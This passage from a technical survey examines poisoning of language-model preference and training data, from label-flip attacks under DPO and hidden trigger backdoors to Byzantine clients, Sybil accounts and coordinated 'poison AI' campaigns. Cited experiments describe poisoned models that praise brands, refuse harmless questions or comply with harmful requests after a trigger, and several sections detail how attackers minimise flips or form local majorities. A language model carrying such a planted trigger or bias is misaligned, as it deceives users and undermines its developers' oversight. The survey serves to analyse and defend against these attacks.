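Insecure code was the exception, and the model wrote it in 60% of open-ended tasks with only 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000. Zephyr could already write both secure and insecure code, so the ratings only had to make the insecure kind more common. Hillel and colleagues conclude that feedback shifts existing behaviour more easily than it introduces a new concept. If so, a campaign to make an assistant careless or biased is more likely to succeed than one to plant an invented fact.

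The attack was also much weaker under DPO, a loss computed on preference pairs. With the same prompts and the same share of poisoned data, the reported rate for the invented animal was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. KTO's rates on the multiple-choice questions were 51% and 65%, although the researchers call the DPO results comparable. There is only one set of DPO results, so it is unclear whether the loss itself or the choice of settings made the difference.

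They did not try the attack on a commercial system, test any defence or train a separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model matters because reinforcement learning uses one to score newly sampled answers. If the claim never appears in those answers, a high score for it has no effect.

### Earlier attacks on preference data

Researchers had poisoned preference data before, but most of them gave the attacker more power than a user has. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker writes the answers too. The goal was to make a model mention a particular company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a favourable or unfavourable tone. The researchers used a language model to write suitable answers and added these to two datasets as extra preference pairs, making up 1% to 5% of the data. The attack succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of target, tone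 and dataset. In the most extreme cases, the trained model praised the target in reply to almost every prompt.

The attacker poisoned both the reward model's data and the example answers that the language model learned to imitate. Baumgärtner and colleagues concluded that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean model already mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers. Someone who can only rate answers would face a similar threshold in a product that uses a reward model.

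In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models under DPO. In one of their two attacks, they edited the preferred answers in 3% of the pairs to mention a brand or a political topic, and added a short trigger sentence to the prompts. The trigger raised the frequency of such mentions by 67 percentage points in Llama-2-7B but by only 2 points in Yi-1.5-6B, a model of similar size. Across the 22 models, the average increase ranged from under 1 point to 82, and larger models were not consistently safer. Results from Zephyr are therefore a poor guide to how another model would respond.

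An attacker who can only change labels resembles a user more closely. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RankPoison, a method that flips the labels of selected pairs, without changing the answers, so that the model learns to write longer answers. It can also limit this effect to questions that contain a trigger word.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, worked out how few flips such an attack needs. Their reward model describes each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and adds them up with trained weights. If the features stay fixed during training, the labels affect the result only through one sum. Write $\phi_i$ for the difference between the features of the two answers in pair $i$, and $\zeta_i$ for the attacker's change to the probability that the first answer wins. Two attacks produce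 the same reward model if they have the same value of

$$\sum_i \zeta_i\, \phi_i.$$

If the model has a single feature, flipping one pair whose answers differ by 4 has the same effect as flipping four pairs whose answers differ by 1. The attacker can therefore search for the smallest set of flips that gives the required sum, which is a standard optimisation problem. This search reduces the number of flips most when the dataset has many more pairs than the model has features, because many different sets of flips then give the same sum.

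Kusaka and colleagues applied this to RankPoison attacks that flipped 5% of the labels. It reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs and by 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000, although on the larger dataset the attacks with fewer flips also lengthened answers less. It did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset with fewer pairs than features.

This attacker has to know the whole dataset and the reward model's features, which no ordinary user does. Even after a 30% reduction, the attack on the larger dataset takes about 5,600 flips, while the attacker in the fake-news test needed only 100 ratings to change the multiple-choice results. The two attacks have different goals, so these numbers are not directly comparable, but an attacker who chooses the prompts can concentrate every rating on one claim.

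### Count or share

A campaign would have to be enormous to supply 10% of a popular assistant's feedback. A growing user base protects the model if the attack depends on the share of poisoned examples, but not if it depends on their number. In the fake-news test, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples there were.

This is partly because each example enters exactly one update in a single pass of training. With batches of 33 examples, the size Hillel and colleagues used, 100 poisoned and 1,000 clean examples make about 33 updates, while 100 poisoned and 10,000 clean ones make about 306. In both cases, the poisoned examples contribute 100 pushes in the same direction. The extra clean examples add updates, which cancel those pushes only if they point the other way. The share would matter more if the developer fixed the number of updates, because stopping the larger run after 33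 updates would use only about 11 of the 100 poisoned examples.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the question on a much larger scale. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

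The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A few dozen poisoned examples made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests when given a trigger. According to a formula fitted to the results, a 70% success rate takes about 23 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 27 in a dataset of 100,000.

The attacker in these experiments wrote both the prompts and the answers, so the exact numbers do not apply to someone who only rates answers. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. Poisoned examples worked best when spread throughout training. When they all came at the beginning, further training on ordinary data eventually removed the behaviour. Examples that directly contradicted the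 attack countered it faster, and 50 to 100 of them greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

If a product retrains every few hours, a campaign's burst of false ratings may therefore fade as later ratings come in. Honest users' ratings may also work against the campaign's claim if many of them ask about the same subject. The clean data in the fake-news test offered little such resistance because it came from a general dataset.

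In earlier work on preference data, Fu and colleagues found that the effect of an attack grew in a regular way with the share of the data that was poisoned. This seemed to suggest that the share matters more than the number of poisoned examples. But the two rise together in a dataset of fixed size, and Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of attacks on assistant training did not vary the mixture to separate them.

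More recent work shows that the amount and kind of clean data can matter after all. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data made poisoned data more effective. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, written in response to prompts with other names or no name, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

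With the poisoned lists alone, nothing in the data shows whether the German influence goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers. The ordinary lists settle this, because they contain the task without the name or the influence. A simple regression model by Clarke and colleagues gives the fraction of the behaviour that the training passes on as

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

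where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for closely matching data, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone pass on 3% of the behaviour. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%.

The formula contains two separate numbers, so the share of poisoned lists alone does not determine the result. In the experiments, the same share had a strong effect in a large dataset and none in a small one. It still took a minimum number of poisoned lists to affect the model, about 500 when there were 100,000 clean ones.

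A feedback campaign's contrived prompts also have features that ordinary prompts lack. If ratings have the same effect as the lists, honest feedback on similar questions could teach the model to repeat a planted claim only when a prompt has the contrived wording. This would protect users who ask plain questions but help an attacker who wants a hidden trigger. Clarke and colleagues did not train on ratings, so this is a conjecture.

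Other attacks need more than a few hundred examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The poisoned data made up 0.0005% of these, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. After the model's later training, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, and it did no better with 20 times as much poisoned data. Preference data may have a similar limit for ambitious attacks. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a trigger that would unlock any harmful request. The attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned.

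The share of corrupt training data clearly matters for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the damage to a model's predictions of clean text grew roughly as a power of that share. Such an attacker has to add more corrupt data as the dataset grows, but someone promoting a narrow claim that nobody else discusses may not have to.

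### The rater and the Byzantine client

The table compares one rater, without accomplices, with one Byzantine client.

| | Rater of a chat assistant | Byzantine client in federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Chooses prompts and ratings. The model writes the answers, and the developer computes the updates. | Chooses every number in the update it sends. |
| Knowledge | Sees the answers to its own prompts, but usually not other people's feedback, the weight of ratings or the training schedule. | Receives the current model in every round it joins. Under the strongest assumptions, it also knows the honest updates and the aggregation rule. |
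| Timing | Acts before training and sees the effect only in a later release, hours or months afterwards. Cannot choose when in training its ratings count. | Acts during training and can adapt its next update to the latest model. |
| Size of influence | Each rating counts as one example, so more influence takes more ratings or more accounts. | Unlimited under a plain average. Clipping or another robust rule limits it. |
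| Traces left | Readable prompts, answers and ratings, and a link to the account if the developer keeps one. | A list of numbers, without the examples that supposedly produced it. |

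## When poisoned data equals a crafted gradient

An update changes the model in the same way whether a Byzantine client crafted it or the developer computed it from false ratings. The practical difference between the two attackers therefore depends on which updates false ratings can produce, and for simple models this can be determined exactly.

### One flipped label

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai studied label flips under DPO for log-linear policies. A log-linear policy describes each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a fixed list of numbers $\psi(x,y)$, called features, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$ on those features:

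$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\psi(x,y')\cdot\theta}}.$$

A network whose layers are all frozen except a last one that scores whole answers would be such a policy. The feature list has length at most 1. For pair $i$, write $v_i$ for the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, a vector of length at most 2, and $z_i$ for the margin by which DPO's implied reward favours the preferred answer. The gradient of the loss on this pair is

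$$-\beta\,(1-\sigma(z_i))\,v_i \ \text{ with the correct label}, \qquad \beta\,\sigma(z_i)\,v_i \ \text{ with the flipped label}.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $\beta v_i$. The margin drops out because the two weights always add up to 1, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector at every point in training.

With $\beta = 0.1$, one flip shifts the summed gradient by at most 0.2. A hundred flips among 10,000 pairs therefore shift the average gradient by at most $100 \times 0.2 / 10{,}000 = 0.002$. The shift reaches this limit only if all 100 vectors have the maximum length and point the same way. If they pointed in random directions, they would largely cancel, and the shift would be about 0.0002.

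*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), also by Yang, Xu and Lai, shows in an experiment that carefully chosen flips change a model more than random ones. They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 preference pairs and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the answer probabilities moved from those of a model trained on clean labels, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities. Random flips gave a divergence of 0.041, and flipping the pairs with the longest $v_i$ gave 0.155. Flips chosen to add up towards a target policy gave 0.289, about seven times the divergence from random flips.

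### Why a small shift can be enough

The effect of a shift as small as 0.002 depends on how strongly the rest of the data opposes it. Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 pairs compare an answer that makes a certain claim with one that does not, and that an honest rater would choose the answer without the claim every time. The other 9,900 pairs have feature differences at right angles to those of the 100, so they push neither towards the claim nor away from it. At the start of training, the 100 correct labels would contribute a gradient of 0.001 against the claim, and flipping them all changes this to 0.001 in favour. Each step then makes the claim slightly more likely. Because no other pair opposes this, the model keeps moving towards the claim until the developer stops training or some penalty holds it back.

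Now suppose 1,000 pairs bear on the claim and the attacker flips 100 of them. The shift is again 0.002, but the 900 honest labels move the model the other way. Training settles where the model's implied preference matches the labels, at 90% against the claim.

More generally, the parameters can move by at most the shift in the gradient divided by the curvature of the loss. Curvature measures how quickly an opposing gradient builds up as the parameters move away from their best values. If the curvature is 0.01, a shift of 0.002 can move the parameters by at most 0.2, but if it is 0.0001, the limit is 20. In Yang and colleagues' stability bounds, the relevant curvature is the smallest in any direction that training can change, and it is small where the pairs' feature differences hardly vary. A penalty for moving away from the starting parameters increases the curvature, but it also limits what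 the model learns from honest users. The fixed vectors help the defender too, because their lengths show before training which flips could do the most harm. A defence called Trim-K removes those pairs.

### How many flips an attack needs

Suppose an attacker wants training to end at particular parameters $\theta^\dagger$. At that point, the clean data produce a total gradient $g^\dagger$ that would pull the model away again, and the flips have to cancel it. Since each flip contributes at most $2\beta$, Yang and colleagues obtain a minimum number of flips:

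$$\text{flips} \ \ge\ \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}.$$

If $g^\dagger$ has length 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. Reducing $\beta$ weakens each flip, but it offers less protection than the formula suggests because $\beta$ also scales every honest pair's gradient.

For this simple model, the bound shows when an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples and when it depends on their share. The vector $g^\dagger$ is a sum over the clean dataset. If honest pairs oppose the target, doubling the dataset roughly doubles both $g^\dagger$ and the number of flips required, so the share matters. If the added pairs have no bearing on the target, $g^\dagger$ and the minimum number of flips stay the same, so the number matters.

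If an attacker wants to dictate the model's behaviour on every prompt, most of the data will counteract the attack. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the number of invented preference pairs such an attack needs. According to Yang and colleagues, that number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

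Even with enough flips, the attacker has to find pairs whose vectors add up to the right total, which is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues therefore developed approximate methods, one of which picks pairs greedily. In later experiments, they used the greedy method on three datasets of 6,000 pairs, with the reverse of what clean training had learned as the target. Flipping 5% of the labels left 67% to 70% of the opposing gradient in place, while flipping 30% left 10% to 17%. Like the reward-model attack by Kusaka and colleagues, this method requires knowledge of the whole dataset, which a rater does not have.

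In a neural network, a flip shifts the gradient by

$$\beta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big),$$

which changes as the parameters change. An attacker can no longer work out one fixed vector per pair, and the proofs above do not apply. But this alone does not stop the attack. In a preliminary test on a very small neural policy, Yang and colleagues calculated the vectors at the target parameters, and flipping 30% of the labels again left only about 10% of the opposing gradient.

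### Turning a gradient into a dataset

Attackers who can write their own examples have more freedom than those who can only flip labels on existing pairs. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, under certain conditions, writing examples can achieve anything that a crafted gradient can.

Their theorem concerns personalized federated learning, in which each user $n$ has a model $\theta_n$ of their own and all users share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

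$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ measures how badly user $n$'s model fits that user's data $D_n$, and the penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the personal models close to the global one. In each round, every user sends the gradient of their own penalty term, $2\lambda(\rho - \theta_n)$, and the server adds these gradients up and takes a step.

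An example with one parameter shows how the proof works. Let $\lambda = 1$, and suppose that ten honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 1. The attacker wants the global model to be 0.

1. **Gradient.** When the global model is 0, each honest user sends $2(0-1) = -2$, for a total of −20. To keep it there, the attacker has to send +20.
2. **Reported model.** A user whose personal model was −10 would honestly send $2(0-(-10)) = 20$. The attacker can therefore replace the crafted gradient with a false personal model of −10.
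3. **Dataset.** The attacker answers a large number of questions as someone with the parameter −10 would. The system learns −10 as the attacker's personal model, and the average of ten 1s and one −10 is 0.

The attacker in the third step follows the training procedure exactly, and only the data are false. The converse also holds, because a Byzantine client could directly send any gradient that a user with poisoned data sends. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that this kind of poisoning works even if users give their data to a trusted central party that does all the training, as happens with recommendation systems. A chat assistant's developer likewise collects users' data and does all the training.

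The proof requires convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) losses and a constant learning rate. The attacker's gradients must also settle towards a fixed value, as the +20 does, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who keeps changing tactics. The system must track which user supplied which data, and it must recover any user's preferred model once that user has supplied enough data, whatever the others supply.

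Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet the last condition if the loss adds up a user's examples instead of averaging them, so that a user with more data has more influence on their own model. A cap on ratings per account would break this condition because the attacker might never supply enough answers to establish a personal model of −10. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable dataset exists. To calculate the +20 in the example, the attacker has to know what the honest users are sending.

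### One attacker against ten honest users

A participant in federated learning can infer this from the global models. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' counter-gradient attack, the attacker uses the last change in the global model to work out the total of the other users' gradients, then sends a vector that would cancel that total and move the model to the target. The attacker needs only the learning rate, the successive global models and the target. The researchers proved that, with the squared penalty above, the global model converges exactly to the target if the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough.

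The experiment used handwritten digits and ten honest users, each with 6,000 images. The attacker wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, which would reduce its accuracy to zero. The crafted gradients achieved this. When the attack was converted into poisoned data, 2,000 poisoned images were enough to relabel all the digits, against 60,000 honest images.

To keep the number of images low, they generated ones for which the labels were about equally likely, since labels for such images reveal the most about where the attacker's model draws its boundaries. Hillel and colleagues' attacker also sought even odds, but to get answers worth rating. Many of the generated images had pixel values outside the normal range, so a simple check could have caught them. The method also worked with valid pixel values but needed far more images.

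The attack failed when the researchers replaced the squared distance in the penalty with the plain distance. No user's gradient can then be longer than $\lambda$, so one attacker can cancel at most about one honest user, much as with the geometric median. The equivalence still holds, but both attacks are weak. The equivalence does not extend to a server that applies a rule such as the trimmed mean to the gradients it receives. In the one-parameter example, the median of ten 1s and one −10 is 1.

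Neural networks do not meet the recovery condition because different parameters can produce the same function, as when two neurons are swapped along with their connections. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore extend the theory only to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed. A gradient attack on such a layer succeeded on small photographs. To do the same with data, an attacker would need inputs that the fixed layers turn into particular vectors. The researchers suggest that a generative model could produce these in some applications. A rater would find this harder because the assistant writes half of each record.

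### Robust training against poisoned data

If crafted gradients were much more harmful than poisoned data under robust aggregation, a developer who faces only raters might do better with a defence designed for them. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that, by one measure, there is little to gain. They looked at how far the honest participants' average loss remains above its minimum after training. With $f$ of $n$ participants corrupt and $f < n/2$, the best achievable error is of the order

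$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu},$$

whether the corrupt participants send crafted updates or merely train on poisoned data. Here $\zeta^2$ limits the variance of the honest participants' gradients, which measures their heterogeneity. The constant $\mu$ describes how steep the loss is when it is above its minimum.

No training method can avoid this error, even when attackers only poison their data and never craft an update, because poisoned data can look exactly like honest disagreement. Suppose that each of ten participants wants a parameter to have a certain value, and that a participant's loss is half the squared distance from that value. Eight want 0 and two want 2. If the two are attackers, the best value for the honest participants is 0. But the attackers could instead be two of the eight who want 0. Then six honest participants want 0 and two want 2, so their best value is 0.5.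 The data are identical in both cases, so the method must give the same answer. The safest choice is 0.25, which leaves an excess loss of about 0.03 either way.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved the matching guarantee against Byzantine clients using the trimmed mean, with honest participants sending a running average of their recent gradients to reduce random noise. The two results grow the same way with $f/n$, $\zeta^2$ and $\mu$, but their constants differ. In the example, the guarantee allows an excess loss of up to 9, nearly 300 times the unavoidable 0.03. A method designed only for poisoned data could still do much better in practice.

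The result also covers only attacks that aim to increase the average loss. A feedback campaign may barely change this average. If a planted claim affects one honest prompt in 100,000 and raises the loss on that prompt by 5, the average rises by 0.00005. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work, so their theorem does not show that robust aggregation would stop such a campaign.

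They also compared poisoning a few participants completely with poisoning everyone a little. Suppose that $f$ participants have entirely false data and each of the others has $b$ false examples out of $m$. The error is then of the order

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2 + \frac{b}{m}\,\sigma^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the gradients within one participant's data. For the same overall fraction of false examples, concentrating them in a few participants does more harm if participants differ from one another more than a single participant's examples do. Farhadkhani and colleagues expect this to be common in federated learning. It is less clear for a chat assistant, because one person may ask about cooking, tax and programming on the same day.

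### Where crafted updates do more harm

A model's generalization error is the difference between its loss on new examples and its loss on the training data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found that Byzantine clients can increase this error more than poisoned data can. They measured how much the trained model's loss on any example can change if a single honest training example changes. A model that depends heavily on individual examples may do much worse on new data than on the training data.

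Their server averages the $n-f$ updates that agree most closely, judged by their variance in the direction where it is largest. For convex losses, corrupt participants add a term to the sensitivity of the order

$$\frac{f}{n-f} \ \text{ with poisoned data}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}} \ \text{ or more with Byzantine clients}.$$

With $n = 100$, these are 0.67 and 1.41 before constants when $f = 40$, and 0.96 and 4.95 when $f = 49$. The bound for Byzantine clients applies when they make up at least a third of the participants. In a simulation with 15 participants, crafted updates also did more harm than poisoned data when less than a third of the participants were malicious, but Boudou and colleagues could not establish whether the gap in that range is more than a constant factor.

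Even poisoned data can make this kind of aggregation unstable. Suppose that two honest participants send 0 and −1, an attacker sends 0.99 to create a near tie, and the server averages the two closest values. The result is about 0.5. If one of the first participant's 50 examples changes from 0 to −1, that participant sends −0.02 instead of 0. The closest pair is then −0.02 and −1, so the average becomes −0.51 and training moves in the opposite direction.

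Byzantine clients can exploit a change in a single honest example more than participants with poisoned data can, because they see the honest updates and can react to them. In Boudou and colleagues' proof, Byzantine clients send updates that push the model one way but stay close enough to some honest updates for the server to select them. If the honest example changes, they notice and send a different value, which moves the model the other way. A participant with poisoned data must choose the data before training starts, and each gradient must come from the loss function, which limits its size.

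Both restrictions apply to raters. They can change their next ratings in response to a new release, but not in response to individual training steps. In federated learning, a server can impose similar restrictions with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let clients prove that an update came from data they had committed to, without revealing the data. A chat assistant's developer doesn't need such proofs because it computes every gradient itself. The proofs also would not reveal whether the data were honest, as Boudou and colleagues note.

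### Teaching a language model to refuse

These theorems assume simpler losses than a language model's. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, compared the two attackers on Llama-2-7B. Ten clients jointly trained the model to follow instructions, and the malicious ones tried to make it refuse harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men or lawyers. In the data-poisoning version, they only added false examples to their training data. In the other, they also changed their local loss function to strengthen the effect.

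With 10% of clients malicious, the model refused 58.75% of questions about the target groups under data poisoning alone and 66.25% when the attackers also changed the loss. With two malicious clients out of ten and a single political target, the refusal rates were 95% and 98% without a defence, and Multi-Krum reduced them only to 92% and 96%. Changing the loss improved the attack's precision more than it raised refusals on the target. Without a defence, the model refused 13% of questions on other topics after data poisoning alone, but only 2% after the loss change.

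Multi-Krum keeps updates that lie close to others, and the malicious updates did not stand out. They were even closer to the previous global model than the honest updates. Al Mamun and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier safety training. The model had already learned to refuse, so the attack only has to make refusal more likely on one topic, which takes a smaller change than teaching it new answers. The same rules did stop attacks that made the model comply with harmful requests.

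This agrees with Hillel and colleagues' finding that ratings shift existing behaviour more easily than they introduce new facts. But the malicious clients in this study wrote the refusals themselves and made up as much as a fifth of the participants. A rater could only reward refusals the assistant had already given.

### Grouped and pooled feedback

A developer who keeps ratings linked to accounts can compute a separate update for each account at every training step and combine the updates with a robust rule. The $(f,\kappa)$ guarantee then holds because it applies to any set of vectors. If the loss meets the theorem's conditions, the limit of order $(f/n)(\zeta^2/\mu)$ on the average loss also holds. Here $f$ is the number of malicious accounts, which must be less than half of the accounts whose updates the developer combines. Because the developer computes the updates, the lower sensitivity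 that Boudou and colleagues proved for poisoned data also applies, for convex losses and the aggregation rule they studied.

Accounts with few ratings weaken these guarantees. Suppose that users' true average gradients have a variance of 0.2, while gradients from a single user's ratings have a variance of 1. If each update uses one rating per user, the variance across honest users' updates is $0.2 + 1 = 1.2$. With ten ratings each, it falls to 0.3, and with 100 ratings to 0.21. The permitted error grows with this variance, so with one rating per user it would be six times what the true differences between users alone would allow.

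Grouping can help even without a robust rule. In the log-linear model with $\beta = 0.1$, the average gradient of one account's ratings has length at most 0.2, whatever the ratings are. If every account counts equally in a plain average, 1% of the accounts can contribute at most 0.002. False labels therefore cannot produce the huge vectors that make plain averaging unsafe against Byzantine clients. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that, when participants' data differ enough, the plain mean's error is of the best possible order against attackers who can only change labels. Robust rules do not always beat the mean in this setting.

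When the developer pools the ratings and averages their gradients, a user's influence grows with the number of ratings they submit. Suppose 990 honest users submit ten ratings each and ten attackers submit 200 each. The attackers have 1% of the accounts but 2,000 of the 11,900 ratings, or about 17%. A guarantee that sets $f/n$ to 1%, the attackers' share of accounts, therefore doesn't apply to the pooled ratings.

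A weaker guarantee is still available. Farhadkhani and colleagues' formula also applies to a pooled dataset, treated as a single participant with $b$ false examples out of $m$, and gives an error of order $(b/m)(\sigma^2/\mu)$. To obtain this guarantee, the developer would have to compute a separate gradient for every rating and take a trimmed mean of those gradients instead of the ordinary average. The variance $\sigma^2$ would include differences between users as well as within each user's ratings. Because $b$ counts ratings, the attackers in the example could raise their share from 17% to more than half, where the guarantee fails, by submitting more ratings from their existing accounts.

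## Coordinated accounts and the honest-majority assumption

If a developer counts accounts instead of ratings, attackers can use more accounts. The guarantees for per-user updates hold only while malicious accounts supply less than half of the updates the developer combines.

A campaign can recruit volunteers who share a cause or enjoy a prank, or it can pay people to rate. One person can also register many fake accounts or take over other people's accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues illustrate the scale of the problem with Facebook's removal of about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

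### Why half is the limit

The equivalence between crafted gradients and poisoned data allowed Farhadkhani and colleagues to prove what no learning algorithm can do, however it combines its users' data. Suppose that $F$ of $N$ users are malicious, and that each honest user $h$ has a preferred model $\theta_h$ and supplies plenty of data that reflect it. A robust algorithm should return a model $\rho$ close to the honest users' average $\bar\theta$:

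$$\lVert \rho - \bar\theta \rVert \;\le\; C \cdot \max_{h,h'} \lVert \theta_h - \theta_{h'} \rVert,$$

apart from an error that vanishes as honest users supply more data. The right-hand side is a constant $C$ times the largest disagreement between two honest users. Once $F \ge N/2$, no algorithm can guarantee this for any $C$.

This is again because poisoned data can look exactly like honest data. Suppose five users' data point to 0 and five other users' data point to 1. If the first five are honest, they agree perfectly, so the right-hand side is zero and the algorithm must return 0. If the other five are honest, it must return 1, and it cannot do both.

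Protection weakens well before that point, because $C$ must be at least $F/(N-F)$. With two attackers among ten users, the error can reach a quarter of the largest honest disagreement, and with four it can reach two thirds.

These limits apply to an algorithm that has only the users' data. A developer may also have trusted examples of its own, as in FLTrust, or evidence that many accounts belong to one person.

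### One person, many accounts

Such evidence is hard to get where anyone can join. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied computer networks with no central authority to verify identities. He argued that one party can always pose as many, except under conditions that no large network meets.

Without an authority, members can test newcomers by giving each one a task, such as a computational puzzle with a time limit. An attacker whose computer is 100 times as powerful as the weakest one the network admits can pass as 100 members. Members must also test all newcomers simultaneously, or the attacker can reuse one computer for any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve this, because if ten members' approval is enough for admission, ten attackers can admit as many invented members as they like.

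Fake identities reduce the share of attackers that a system can tolerate. If a system tolerates a fraction $\varphi$ of malicious identities and each attacker can present $g$ identities, it tolerates only a fraction $\varphi/g$ of malicious participants. With $\varphi = 1/2$ and $g = 100$, the limit is 0.5% of participants.

The developer of a chat assistant is a central authority and could demand proof of identity. But if it accepts anyone with an email address, it relies on email providers to limit how many addresses one person can get. Douceur warned that unrelated changes can undermine protection that depends on someone else's system in this way. His example was a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, when a proposed privacy feature would soon loosen central control over those addresses.

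### A majority of those who rate

A campaign rarely needs half of all users. Suppose an assistant has a million users, and only 340 rate its answers to a niche question. Forty are honest, and their ratings would each raise some parameter by 1. The other 300 accounts belong to a campaign, and each would lower it by 1. Users who did not rate the answers contribute zero. The campaign has 0.03% of the users but 88% of the raters.

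| Rule | Change if the developer combines the 340 raters | Change if the developer combines all users |
|---|---|---|
| Median | −1 | 0 |
| Plain mean | −0.76 | −0.00026 |

The median over the raters follows the campaign, and 41 accounts would have been enough for that. The median over all users is unaffected by the campaign, but also by the 40 honest people who were trying to correct the model. The plain mean over all users shifts very slightly in the campaign's direction, and small shifts can add up during training if no other data counteract them.

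*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) demonstrates a local majority with handwritten digits. Each of ten honest clients held images of a different digit. One malicious client with images of 1s labelled as 7s caused the model to classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two such clients raised this to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The two were a sixth of all clients but two thirds of those with images of 1s. Adding honest clients with other digits would not have removed that majority.

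### Campaigns that supply text

The best-known campaign against a chatbot used messages rather than ratings. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a bot that learned language from people who talked to it on Twitter and other services. In less than a day it was praising Hitler, as CNN (2016) reported, and Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack". Users had discovered that Tay would post whatever they told it to repeat, which requires no learning. But a report in the AI Incident Database, which describes the attackers as users of the forum 4chan, also mentions offensive replies that nobody had dictated. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay's answer brought up Hitler, which suggests that it had learned from the attackers' messages. Microsoft took Tay offline and, in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), promised to bring it back only once the company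 could better anticipate malicious intent.

Ten years later, people were organising openly to feed false text to AI systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a movement that hopes to make future models unreliable by corrupting what they learn from. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit community founded that January, with 46,000 followers. After coordinated posts claimed that President Donald Trump had died of rabies, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim for some time. Reddit took no action against the community because it considered the posts obvious satire.

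A search summary usually draws on web pages that the system retrieves when someone asks a question, so the rabies story may never have changed a model's parameters. If a developer later trains a model on such posts, the posts can change it, as the 250 planted documents did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. In both cases, the campaigners write every word themselves and need no account with the AI's developer, so account checks would not stop them. Raters need an account and can only judge what the model has written, but their judgements go directly to the developer.

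### Campaigns that supply votes

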